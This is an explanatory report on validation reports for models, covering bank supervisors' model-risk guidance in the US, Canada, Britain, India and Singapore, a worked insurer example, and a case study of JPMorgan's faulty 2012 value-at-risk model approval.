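# Validation Reports for AI Models

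## What a validation report is and who signs it

A validation report is a written assessment of whether a model is fit for a stated use. The main reason to ask for one is that the people who write it did not build the model. The model may be a formula that estimates what a bank could lose tomorrow, software that warns a hospital ward of sepsis, or a chatbot. *Guideline E-23* (2025) is the guidance on model risk from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises Canada's banks and insurers. It divides any model into three components: the data that go in, the processing that finds relationships in those data, and the result in a form that people can use.

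Whether a model is fit depends on what it is used for. US bank regulators warn in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if people misapply it. For example, a model that forecasts next month's insurance claims well enough to plan staffing may be useless for deciding whether to refuse one customer's claim. A validator who calls that model "good" without naming the use tells the insurer very little.

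The practice is most settled in finance. *SS1/23* (2023), a statement from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, makes independent validation one of five principles for managing model risk. It covers every kind of model that informs a business decision, including models from outside vendors. Singapore's central bank has treated independent validation or review of higher-risk AI before deployment as good practice, according to Mondaq's *Managing Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's summary. It then issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions in October 2026, which take effect a year later, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Hospitals, government testers and AI companies seldom produce a single document called a validation report, but they produce most of its parts, often under other names.

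### The developer's own documents

The developer, the team or company that built the model, usually documents it at length. OSFI expects this documentation to cover how to set up and run the model, its data and assumptions, restrictions on its use, the role of expert judgement, and the developer's tests. A model card is a much shorter fact sheet of the same kind. ITFA (2025), a trade-finance association, included a sample card for a machine-learning model in guidelines for financial institutions and vendors. A system card is a longer document that an AI company publishes with a new model, usually including results from the company's own safety tests.

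None of these is a validation report, however thorough or candid. A developer can report that a model scored 91% on a test. The validator has to ask whether the test resembles the intended use, whether the score holds when the test is repeated on fresh data, and whether 91% is good enough given the consequences of an error. The validator then has to advise someone with authority on what to do. Some system cards include results from outside testers, which makes them a little more like validation reports, but the developer still decides what to publish, and the card need not contain anyone else's judgement on whether a particular hospital or bank should use the model.

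The validator still starts from the developer's documents, which are the first evidence. If they are not detailed enough to follow, that is a weakness worth recording.

### The parts of the report

The report opens with intended use and scope, which cover what people will do with the output, whom it applies to, and which uses are off limits. Every later section depends on this one, so a vague entry here undermines the rest.

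The data section comes next and covers where the data came from and whether they resemble the cases the model will handle. OSFI wants data that are accurate, representative of the target population, traceable to their source and recent enough for the purpose. The design review then covers whether the method makes sense for the task and whether its assumptions are reasonable, which bank supervisors call conceptual soundness. Some models are too intricate to check by reasoning from theory. For those, the Federal Reserve accepts that it may be more practical to compare the model with others or to measure which inputs drive its outputs.

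The test results show how well the model performs on cases that the developer did not use to build it. Where time allows, they include outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what then happened. Because ordinary tests mostly contain ordinary cases, a model can do well on them and still be easy to fool. In red-teaming, testers therefore try to make the model fail or cause harm, and the report describes what they tried, how often it worked, and how much access and effort it took.

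The challenger comparison checks whether another model would do the job as well with less trouble. The model in use or proposed for use is the champion. A challenger is a different model that the validator, or the developer under the validator's supervision, runs on the same task and data. It is often simpler, because the comparison is usually meant to show whether the champion's performance justifies its complexity and risk. Institutions sometimes already have a challenger, since OSFI expects them to keep a retired model for a period as a benchmark or fallback.

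After the evidence, the report describes the model's limitations and findings, which readers easily confuse. A limitation is a boundary that users must live with, such as a type of customer on whom there are no data, and people should not trust the output beyond it. A finding is a recorded weakness that someone has to repair, and it has a severity, an owner and a date. Severity is how much the weakness matters for this use. On a simple scale, a high finding blocks the use until someone repairs or contains it, a medium one needs repair by a set date, and a low one can wait for the next routine review. A finding without an owner and a date tends to reappear unchanged a year later.

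Residual risk is what could still go wrong once every safeguard is working. It makes sense only beside inherent risk, the risk a model carries before safeguards and limits on use are counted. The gap between the two shows how much the organisation relies on its controls. If a model has high inherent risk and low residual risk, somebody should check that those controls exist outside the document. OSFI uses the inherent rating to set how deep and how frequent reviews must be, and does not expect the residual rating to drive the main oversight. That seems right, because an institution that set the depth of review by residual risk could justify a light review by promising good safeguards.

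Supervisors differ somewhat on what "inherent" includes. Canada's OSFI counts both the model's own characteristics and how much the institution depends on it. The Federal Reserve applies the term only to the model's assumptions, complexity, inputs and data constraints, and treats the size and importance of the model's use separately. OSFI's broader definition is more useful outside banking, because a crude model can do great harm if enough people depend on it.

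The last two parts are the conditions and the decision. The conditions are the terms on which people may use the model, such as a narrower scope, an extra human check, closer monitoring or a repair by a certain date. The decision states whether the organisation may use the model for the stated purpose, and until when. The validator should review the model again if the model or its data changes, if it breaches its performance thresholds, or when a scheduled review date arrives.

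### Who does what

The model owner is accountable for the model within the organisation, coordinates its development, deployment and monitoring, and maintains its records. The same person or unit can be both owner and developer, and OSFI also allows the owner to be a user, someone who relies on the model's outputs to make business decisions.

It does not extend that latitude to the validator, whose review must be independent of development. (OSFI calls the validator the "reviewer".) The validator, who may be an employee in another department or an outside firm, tests the developer's claims and gives an opinion. The approver is the person or committee that considers that opinion and decides whether the organisation may use the model. For a risky model, the approver is often a senior committee.

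The Federal Reserve describes internal audit's job as judging whether the organisation's model-risk practices are rigorous and whether staff follow the policies. An auditor would ask, for instance, whether anyone closed last year's findings, but would not rebuild the model or repeat the validation. The European Banking Authority's *Consultation paper on the supervisory handbook on the validation of IRB rating systems* (2022), a draft on the models banks use to rate borrowers, likewise places validators between the unit that controls credit risk and internal audit, as a second layer of defence.

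A validation report normally needs at least two signatures, the validator's for the opinion and the approver's for the decision. It is sensible to have the owner sign as well, to accept the findings and the repair dates, since the owner will have to find the money and staff for the repairs.

### Opinion or veto

A validator can approve a model, approve it with conditions, or object. Approval means the validator accepts that the evidence supports the stated use and that no serious problems are outstanding. Conditional approval permits use subject to limits or to repairs by a set date. The conditions must be specific enough for someone to check, which "use with caution" is not. An objection means the evidence does not support the use, either because the model is bad or because it is good but the developer has not shown it.

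In many organisations these words describe only a recommendation. Under OSFI's guideline, the validator reports findings and an overall recommendation, and the approver decides. The validator cannot stop a model alone, because the approver may accept one with known weaknesses if other measures compensate for them or if the people responsible for the model justify using it anyway. British practice also gives the validator no veto, but it expects more of the approver. According to KPMG's *PRA model risk management principles* (2023), whoever approves a model should make sure that staff act on the validator's recommendations for repair or redevelopment.

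A veto is attractive because an opinion is easy to overrule when a launch date is near and the people who want the launch are senior to the validator. But a veto makes the validator partly responsible for the business decision, and so gives them a past decision to defend at the next review. It can also make them timid, because every serious objection becomes a fight over the launch. A workable compromise is to let only someone more senior than an ordinary approval requires overrule an objection, and to require written reasons. With or without a veto, the validator needs enough standing to get a model changed, which bank supervisors include in "effective challenge."

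The Federal Reserve recognizes that a model may be used before validation is complete when there is an urgent business need. In that case, it looks for closer attention to the model's limitations, notice of them to the people affected, and controls such as limits on use or tighter monitoring.

### A one-page summary

Long reports usually begin with a single page for the approver. The example below is for a model at an invented motor insurer. The insurer receives 10,000 claims a month and has enough investigators to review 500 of them. It currently uses a paper checklist to choose the 500. The new model would rank all the claims, and investigators would review the top 5%.

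| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use and scope | Rank private-car claims for human review. Staff may not use the rank to refuse a claim. |
| Data | 30,000 past claims, all of which the old checklist had flagged. |
| Design review | Sound method for ranking. The model may overlook kinds of fraud that the checklist never caught. |
| Test results | Investigators examined a random 2,000 claims in full and found 60 improper ones. The model's top 100 contained 24 of the 60. |
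| Red-team findings | Two claims handlers tried to push 50 top-ranked claims down the list. Rewording the accident description worked on 4. Splitting one claim into two smaller ones worked on 31. |
| Challenger comparison | Improper claims in the top 100: champion 24, simple eight-input formula 22, old checklist 15. |
| Limitations | No evidence on commercial vehicles. |
| Findings | High: split claims escape review (owner: head of claims systems; 31 March). Medium: no clear advantage over the simple formula (owner: lead developer; 30 June). |
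| Inherent and residual risk | Inherent: high. Residual: medium. Each month about 380 honest customers will wait longer for payment, and about 180 improper claims will go through. |
| Conditions | Private cars only. Until the repair, a clerk groups claims from the same policy by hand. Investigators also review 50 random claims a month. |
| Decision | Validator: approve with conditions. Owner: accepts findings and dates. Approver: approves for 12 months. |

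The random sample of 2,000 was expensive, but the validator was right to insist on it. Normally the insurer learns the truth only about claims that somebody investigates. If the validator had tested the model only on those, the result would have shown how well it does on claims the checklist had already picked out, rather than on the claims it will handle in use. The 50 random reviews a month provide the same kind of evidence after launch.

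The residual-risk entry is calculated from the same sample. If 60 of 2,000 claims are improper, the insurer can expect about 300 in a month's 10,000. The model puts 40% of improper claims (24 of 60) in its top 5%, so investigators who review those 500 claims would find about 120 of the 300 and miss 180. The other 380 claims they review would be honest.

The approving committee could reasonably read this page and ask for the simple formula instead. The champion beat it by two claims out of 60, which could easily be luck, and the formula would be easier to explain to a customer who complains. If the validator had objected outright over the split claims, but the head of claims wanted the model running before the winter, the committee could still launch it and record its reasons, provided the validator's role was only to give an opinion. If the validator had a veto, the insurer would keep its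 checklist until the repair was done.

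## What US bank supervisors ask of a validation report

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued guidance on model risk. Bankers called it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter, and for fifteen years it contained most of what US supervisors wanted from a validation report. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with a shorter text, SR 26-2, in which they ask less of banks and leave out the newest kinds of AI.

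### The 2011 guidance

Under SR 11-7, a validation report was to state which aspects of the model the validators had reviewed, where the model might fall short under a range of economic conditions, and whether the bank should adjust it or add other controls. The report was also to include a clear summary of the model's purpose, its results in accessible form, its major limitations and its key assumptions. If the validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was to keep the model out of use, or allow it only under tight constraints, until they were fixed.

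For the report, validators judged whether the model's design was sound, checked that the model kept working as conditions changed, and compared its forecasts with what happened. The agencies set no numerical pass marks, and they expected more of large, complex banks than of small ones. They wanted banks to review every model at least once a year, mainly to decide whether the existing validation was still good enough. This review takes less work than validating the model again. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models annually.

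The agencies generally wanted validators who neither built nor used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. Developers could do some of the testing, as long as an independent party reviewed that work critically and added tests. Separate reporting lines could help support independence, but the agencies said they would judge it by actions and outcomes.

SR 11-7 also covered benchmarking at length, meaning the comparison of a model's inputs and outputs with those from other data or other models. A bank might compare its daily pricing model with a more accurate one that takes too long to run every day, or its credit model with one from a vendor. Banks were expected to investigate a large difference, but it did not prove the bank's model wrong, because the benchmark was only another prediction. Close agreement counted in the model's favour, though the agencies warned against taking too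 much comfort from it. The warning makes sense because two models built on data from the same ten good years will agree about the next recession and may both be wrong. This kind of benchmarking was mainly a check on accuracy, and comparing the model in use (the champion) with a simpler challenger goes further.

JPMorgan approved a faulty model for estimating its trading losses nine months after US bank supervisors issued SR 11-7, so clear instructions did not guarantee a sound review.

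### What SR 26-2 covers

The new guidance applies to quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with many complex models may also need it.

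How much validation a model needs depends largely on its materiality, which the Federal Reserve bases on the model's exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, and the bank can often measure it, for instance by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is a matter of judgement. A model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement or manage its financial risks generally counts as riskier than one that does neither. A complicated model that chooses which customers receive a leaflet may therefore need little more than an entry in the bank's records and an occasional check, while a simple formula that calculates how much to set aside against losses on $20 billion of mortgages needs a thorough review. The bank should also watch for changes that would make an immaterial model material, such as the marketing department starting to use the leaflet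 model to set interest rates.

Banks also need to consider models together. Two models that each pass review can fail at the same time if they share a data source or an assumption about house prices. A validator who sees one model at a time would have trouble noticing this, which is one reason to keep an inventory of all the bank's models.

To assess conceptual soundness, the validator examines and documents the model's design, including the main modelling choices, assumptions, expert judgements and data selection. The validator also checks the quality and coverage of the developer's own tests. In out-of-sample testing, the developer tries the model on cases held back from the data used to build it, while in out-of-time testing the cases come from a different period. A model built on loans from 2013 to 2019 could do very well on held-back loans from those years and still fail badly on loans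 from 2020, so a report that gives only the out-of-sample score leaves out the harder test.

The results of outcomes analysis need interpretation. Suppose a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers (2%) will default within a year, and 260 do. If borrowers defaulted independently, the standard deviation would be about 14 (the square root of 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), and an excess of 60 would be far too large to be chance. But one factory closure can push hundreds of borrowers into default together, so the validator has to work out whether the year was unusual or the model is wrong.

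The pattern of the errors helps the bank choose a remedy. If every group of borrowers defaulted about 30% more than predicted, the bank might recalibrate the model by raising all its predictions by 30%. If nearly all the extra defaults came from self-employed borrowers, that correction would make the predictions worse for everyone else, and the bank would probably have to redevelop the model. The agencies let each bank set its own thresholds for acceptable error. A validation report is more convincing if it shows that the bank chose its thresholds before it saw the results.

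Monitoring continues this work after launch. The bank checks whether changes in its products, customers, data or markets have made the model less reliable, and tracks the limitations that validators identified at the start. If performance declines, the bank can apply an overlay, a manual adjustment to the model's output. An overlay is quick, but it should have an end date, because otherwise the bank may keep relying on an outdated guess about the model's error.

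The agencies have become more permissive about letting banks use a model before validation is finished. SR 11-7 dealt with cases in which a bank could not finish validation because the data or market prices did not exist. SR 26-2 gives the example of an urgent business need, which is much easier to claim, and sets no deadline for finishing the validation. A careful validator would put a deadline in the report, along with a list of the remaining tests.

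The seller of a vendor model may refuse to hand over the code, the data or the method. The Federal Reserve says the same principles still apply. The bank's own staff or an outside party should validate the model, and the bank should learn what it can about the model's design, development data and performance. The bank should also document and justify any changes it makes to suit its own business. If it cannot see inside the model, it will have to get most of its evidence by running the model on its own customers and comparing the results with what happened. The agencies do not say how much weight a bank may give to a validation that the vendor commissioned.

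### Effective challenge

Effective challenge is central to both versions of the guidance. The Federal Reserve now defines it as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risk and bring about appropriate changes, from development through monitoring. They need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed.

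Effective challenge requires expertise, independence and influence, but people often have only two of the three. A professor hired for a month may have the expertise and independence but no power to make a trading desk change anything. The head of that desk understands the model and has the authority to change it, but may earn a bonus from the trades it permits. A senior auditor may be independent and influential but unable to follow the mathematics. None of them can provide effective challenge alone, but a bank could combine these qualities, for example by having the professor report to an executive who has no stake in the desk's profits.

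The 2011 version called the three elements incentives, competence and influence. It included independence under incentives and linked it to staff pay and the bank's culture. SR 26-2 still mentions conflicts of interest between development and validation groups, but no longer mentions pay. That is a loss, because validators whose bonuses depend on the profits of the business under review have a reason to review it leniently, regardless of whom they report to.

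Standing is the hardest of the three to show on paper. A useful test in the 2011 guidance was whether the bank had a record of changing models, or their use, because of validation. A report can supply some of this evidence by listing what the developer changed after each round of comments. If a validation team has reviewed forty models in five years and none has changed, probably nobody has to act on the team's findings, though the developers may just be very good.

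### What the agencies loosened

The most practical change for report writers is that SR 26-2 doesn't describe a validation report. A short paragraph on documentation mentions tracking recommendations, responses and exceptions, and the agencies leave the rest to the bank. SR 26-2 also drops the annual review and most of the material on benchmarking, which now appears as one option for assessing conceptual soundness. Banks would be sensible to keep using the 2011 list of contents, because an approver still needs to know what the validators looked at and what they found.

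The agencies now also say that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". In 2011 they already judged independence by actions and outcomes, but they have since dropped the general expectation that validators have no responsibility for the model and no stake in the result. This helps a bank where only a few people understand the models and a separate validation department would be separate mostly in name. But rigour is harder for an examiner to check than a reporting line, because judging it takes an expert who is willing to repeat some of the tests. The written report therefore has to provide more of the evidence that the review was rigorous.

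SR 26-2 states that non-compliance with it will not, by itself, lead to supervisory criticism. The legal position is the same as before, because the 2021 regulations that the agencies cite in a footnote already stopped examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance. Examiners can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk, but they have to show the danger in the particular case. The statement about non-compliance probably matters more inside banks. A validator who wanted another six weeks of testing could once tell an impatient executive that examiners would ask about it, but that argument is now weaker.

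The most disputed change is in footnote 3, where the agencies exclude generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which can take actions such as sending a payment. Their reason is that both are new and changing quickly. Other machine-learning models remain covered. Banks are supposed to use their own risk management to decide on controls for the excluded systems.

There is a reasonable case for this approach. The agencies argue that a practice suited to one bank can be inappropriate at another that has different risks or uses the same model for a different purpose. A small lender that spends its budget re-examining a harmless model each year has less left to examine a model that could cause it to fail. Guidance written for numerical estimates also fits generative AI badly. A bank can eventually check a default forecast against what happened, but no later event settles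 whether a chatbot's summary of a loan file was good. Detailed rules written in early 2026 might soon have become outdated, and the OCC said in April that the agencies planned to ask for information on model risk, including banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

Critics object to the gap in the meantime. American Banker's *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers must now sort out many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, for themselves. It cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that standard insurance policies left significant gaps in cover. The growth figure is weak evidence about banks, because there were few generative AI systems to sue over in 2021. The insurance gaps are more troubling, because a bank could lack both a supervisor's standard and insurance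 cover.

Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks. The senator argues that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI.

Oddly, the exclusion also means that if a bank switches from an ordinary statistical model to an AI agent for deciding on small-business loans, those decisions fall outside the guidance. The loans and the customers are the same, and the agent is probably harder to check. A better footnote would have kept the general principles in force for such systems and left only the methods open.

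### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title uses a recent executive order's term for the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence. The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic systems, because SR 26-2 already covers the others.

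The OCC's supervisory framework for bank use of super intelligence has sixteen components, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The component on model risk comes closest to SR 26-2. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, some of the established principles may be instructive for developing, validating and monitoring these systems. Banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to the consequences of failure and to how quickly the system changes. They may also allow for reliance on outside providers and for non-determinism, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs.

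Each of those features weakens an ordinary validation report. If a system answers the same question correctly eight times out of ten, a single test is weak evidence of its reliability, so the validator has to repeat the question and report the spread of results. If the provider updates the model every month, a January report may describe a system that no longer exists by March. The validator should record the exact version tested and say which changes would require a new test. Singapore's pilot with applications built on language models ran into practical problems of this kind.

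Testing has its own component, and the range, rigour, frequency and independence of tests may depend on how material the use is. Independent challenge shares a component with internal audit. Both belong to the assurance group, which is meant to provide evidence that controls continue to work. The OCC also says that uses with higher consequences may warrant more independent validation, so it might be acceptable for a team to test its own drafting assistant but not its own payments agent.

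The OCC adds an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. A bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank has transferred to the system, and the degree of human oversight, more than by the system's technical sophistication. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Other relevant factors include whether the bank can reverse the action, how sensitive the data are, and what the system has permission to access.

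Human oversight can mean a human in the loop, who reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, or a human on the loop, who watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The table applies these ideas to three invented uses at a bank.

| Use | What the system can do | Human oversight | Reasonable validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model drafts internal credit memos | Writes text that only staff see | In the loop: an analyst edits every memo | The developer's tests, with a spot check by a validator |
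| Chatbot explains overdraft fees | Gives answers that customers act on | On the loop: staff watch live chats and can take over | Independent tests before launch and after each model update |
| Rules-based agent pays suppliers up to $50,000 | Moves money, often irreversibly | None before payment | Full independent validation, red-teaming and a rehearsed shutdown |

Validators who rank these systems by consequences will focus on the payments agent, where a mistake does the most harm. If they ranked by technical complexity, they would spend most of their effort on the first two systems.

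The framework's weakness is that it sets no expectations for banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks will read it anyway, because it shows them what an examiner may ask. But if an examiner finds that a bank never validated an agent that approves loans, neither SR 26-2 nor the framework contains a rule the examiner could cite. The examiner would have to show that the bank broke a law or that the practice was unsafe or unsound. The framework also comes from the OCC alone, so it does not direct examiners from the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

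### India, Britain and Canada

India's central bank has taken the opposite approach to vendor models. *RBI Proposes AI and Model Risk Management Norms for Co-op Banks* (Jha, 2026) reported on a draft in June, and the Reserve Bank of India issued its guidance on 3 December 2026. According to *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (EconoTimes, 2026), institutions should arrange independent validation even when the provider has already supplied a validation, certificate or other assurance. They also remain accountable for the outcomes of any model they buy.

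This is the better rule for important models. A vendor wants to make the sale, and even an honest vendor has usually tested the product on other institutions' customers. A fraud model that works well for a large bank in Mumbai may do poorly at a rural co-operative whose members make few card payments. Cost is a real objection, however, because the guidance covers institutions from foreign banks to rural co-operatives, and hundreds of them could pay for similar tests of the same product. Small institutions could reduce the expense by sharing the technical review and testing only the local results themselves.

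The Reserve Bank also wants a board committee to approve every model in the highest risk tier, and institutions to review their tiers at least once a year. People must be able to override, suspend or switch off an AI system. Reviews should also address automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, and the fatigue of checking hundreds of decisions a day. Both are good subjects for a validation report, since a human check is useful only if the reviewer sometimes disagrees with the machine. EconoTimes adds that more AI-specific requirements may follow, with no timetable so far.

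Britain's SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. It is firmer than SR 26-2 on validation, which it treats as continuing, independent challenge, and it expects banks to make a named senior manager responsible for the overall framework. Its definition of a model also covers qualitative outputs, so it can include a language model that writes credit assessments. Canada's E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, expressly includes AI and machine learning.

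## How JPMorgan approved a faulty value-at-risk model in 2012

The model that JPMorgan Chase approved in January 2012 was a conventional statistical model with no machine learning. This report includes the case because investigators later published how the bank's own validators reached their decision, which outsiders rarely see. A task force of the bank's managers reported in January 2013, and the staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in March. The subcommittee's hearing record, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), contains both reports and dozens of internal emails.

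Value at risk (VaR) is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely over a set period. If a portfolio has a one-day VaR of $100 million at 95% confidence, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in twenty.

### A new model in the middle of a breach

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested the bank's spare deposits. In London it also traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. These positions grew from $4 billion at the start of 2011 to $51 billion at the end of that year and $157 billion at the end of March 2012, according to a bank summary among the Senate subcommittee's exhibits.

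In January the bank as a whole exceeded its VaR limit of $125 million. An internal notice attributed the rise to credit positions that the CIO had been adding since late December. Staff asked senior managers for a one-off exception to the limit, and the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, replied, "I approve."

The CIO had a reasonable case for a new model. Many of its positions were tranches, which are slices of a pool of company debts that absorb losses in a set order. The value of a tranche depends heavily on whether companies default together, and the old model handled that risk poorly. One employee wrote in January that the new model had "a much better explanation" for recent changes in VaR.

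The CIO also expected the new model to lower its VaR, by 44% to $57 million according to an email about the figures for 19 January. A month earlier, staff had estimated that changes to several risk models would together reduce the portfolio's risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold, by $7 billion. The VaR model accounted for only $0.5 billion of that, so the CIO probably wanted it more for relief from the VaR limit than for the capital reduction.

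### What the Model Review Group tested

A specialist in the CIO built the model and reported to one of the unit's traders. The task force found that the modeller had never built a VaR model before and had asked for more help than the bank provided. The model then went to the Model Review Group, the bank's in-house validators, for approval.

The group ran a back-test, a form of outcomes analysis that compares each day's VaR with the portfolio's gain or loss. The test covered only some of the trading days in a two-month period. The CIO told the validators that it lacked the data for a longer test, and they accepted this.

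A short back-test can still be useful, but it loses statistical power quickly as days are left out. Two months contain about forty trading days, and at 95% confidence losses should exceed VaR on about two of them. If a model reported only half the true VaR, and daily results were independent and normally distributed, losses would exceed the reported VaR on about eight days. A validator who rejected any model with five or more such days would catch this faulty model about 93% of the time and wrongly reject a sound one about 5% of the time. With only fifteen days of data, a validator who rejected models with three or more such days would miss the faulty model more than a third of the time.

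The validators could also have easily compared the new model's results with those of the old model, which the bank was still running every day. According to the task force, they did not. They reasoned that the new model would be more accurate because it was more sophisticated, instead of testing its accuracy as a validation should.

The CIO's staff did make the comparison. The first three rows of the table come from emails in the Senate record. The last row comes from a Financial Times report quoted in Naked Capitalism's *JP Morgan Loss Bomb Confirms That It’s Time to Kill VaR* (2012). The bank published the figures in that row only after the losses had begun.

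| VaR reported for | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| CIO, forecast from 18 January positions | about $102 million | $57 million |
| CIO, 26 January | over $115 million | about $76 million |
| Whole bank, 26 January (old) and 27 January (new) | $161 million | $108 million |
| CIO, first quarter of 2012 | $129 million | $67 million |

Either of the first two rows was reason enough to hold up the review until someone could explain the gap. The new model's lower figure was not necessarily wrong, since the old model may have been too pessimistic. But the validators could have run the ten largest positions through both models to see where the results differed. They could also have asked why the new model's figure for the CIO had risen by a third in about a week, from $57 million to $76 million.

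### Pressure and conditions

On 23 January the trader told the modeller by email to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation" and in another quantitative team. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the task force's conclusion that there was some evidence the Model Review Group sped up its review because of the pressure, and that the group may have become more willing to overlook operational flaws.

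In a CIO email a few days later, the writer expected final approval on Monday 30 January, with the new method applying to Friday's figures, and added, "Limit issues should therefore cease beginning from Monday." The writer seems to have regarded the validators' decision as a formality and the new model as the way to end the breach.

In a draft of their review, the validators told the CIO to go ahead with the model even though they had noticed problems. They warned that the CIO calculated VaR on spreadsheets, using a manual process that was error-prone and hard to scale up. They told the CIO to re-examine its data and look for other sources. They also wanted it to verify the data for days when dealers' prices differed widely from those of JPMorgan's investment bank.

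The main condition of the approval was that the CIO automate the calculation. The task force found that the Model Review Group had wanted this done at the same time as the approval, but had no basis for thinking it was possible. Neither the group nor the CIO's risk managers checked whether it had been done. *The Importance of Excel* (2013) recounts that the validators discovered only after the losses that the calculation had not been automated. The CIO had been copying and pasting data between spreadsheets throughout.

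In April, staff found a problem with the market data in the calculation and estimated that it had understated the portfolio's VaR by about $10 million for five business days. The bank treated this warning as a one-off error. The employee who ran the model reported to the person who had created it, so it would have been awkward for the employee to suggest checking the whole model.

A better approval would have expired on a fixed date, say 31 March, unless the validators had confirmed the automation themselves. Until then, the bank could have run both models and applied its limit to the higher figure. This would have taken almost no extra work, since the old model already existed, and the traders would have had much less to gain from a quick approval.

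### The spreadsheet error

When the validators re-examined the model after the losses, they also found a formula error. The model needed the relative change in each hazard rate, which is the yearly chance of default implied by market prices. The modeller meant to subtract the old rate from the new one and divide the difference by their average, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum.

Suppose a company's hazard rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%. The difference is 0.2, the average is 2.1 and the sum is 4.2.

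- Intended calculation: 0.2 ÷ 2.1 = 9.5%
- Spreadsheet's calculation: 0.2 ÷ 4.2 = 4.8%

Because the spreadsheet divided by the sum of the two rates instead of their average, it halved every change it handled. If a portfolio lost $10 million for each 1% relative rise in the hazard rate, the model would record a $95 million loss as $48 million. A VaR model uses many such past changes to estimate how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day, so halving them all makes the estimate too low.

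The task force thought the error had probably halved the volatility in the calculation and lowered VaR, but could not say by how much. The error might not have affected every instrument, and changes in correlation would have offset some of its effect. The old model's first-quarter figure was nearly double the new one's, but the models also differed by design, so the spreadsheet error may not account for the entire gap.

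The task force also could not establish when the error entered the spreadsheet. If it was there in January, a validator could have found it in minutes by putting two easy numbers into the formula and checking the answer by hand. If someone introduced it in February, no review before approval could have caught it, and the only protection would have been automation with controls on later changes. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) describes this as a familiar danger, because other users can add errors as a spreadsheet circulates through a company.

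### The fall in VaR and the rise in losses

JPMorgan applied the new model to its figures for 27 January. The bank's total VaR fell by $53 million in a day, to $108 million, and the daily email attributed the fall to the CIO's new model. The bank went from $36 million above its limit to $17 million below it, mainly because it had changed how it measured the risk.

The limit stayed at $125 million. The bank had set it for the old model's figures, so the same limit allowed more risk once the new model produced lower ones. When a bank adopts a model that gives much lower readings, the validation report should state whether the limits that depend on it also need to be lowered.

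The CIO roughly tripled its credit positions between the end of December and the end of March. In May the bank called the new model inadequate and returned to the old one. The task force reported a loss of about $6 billion, while *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*, a press report reproduced by Better Markets, put it at more than $6.2 billion. According to the press report, the bank used at least four VaR models for the portfolio between January 2012 and April 2013. Anyone comparing the portfolio's VaR over that period would have needed to know which model produced each figure.

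Even a correct VaR would not have forecast a loss of that size, because it measures risk over a single day and the CIO could not have sold its positions in a day. According to an April email, the CIO's position in one credit index was $82.2 billion, equal to 10 to 15 days of the whole market's trading in that index. A validation report could have listed as a limitation that one-day VaR would understate the risk of any position too large to sell quickly.

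### What more staff or more authority would have changed

With more people and time, the Model Review Group could have run a longer back-test, rebuilt part of the calculation independently and explained the gap between the models. Any of these steps would have had a good chance of exposing an understated VaR. More staff could also have checked in February whether the CIO had automated the spreadsheets. Lack of resources is therefore a reasonable explanation for the formula error and the neglected condition.

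The validators already knew that the calculation was manual and error-prone, and they approved the model anyway. A larger team would have been more certain of the same problem, so the team's size does not explain the approval very well. To stop the model, the validators had to be able to refuse it while a business in breach of its limit was pressing for an answer.

On paper, the group probably had something close to a veto, since the emails show CIO staff waiting for its approval before they switched models. But it seems to have lacked the standing that effective challenge requires. Some of the CIO's own risk managers also did not consider themselves independent enough to challenge the office's practices, according to a task force finding reported by CFO, a magazine for finance executives. The CIO's chief risk officer was new in early 2012 and was still learning the job while the traders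 built the positions.

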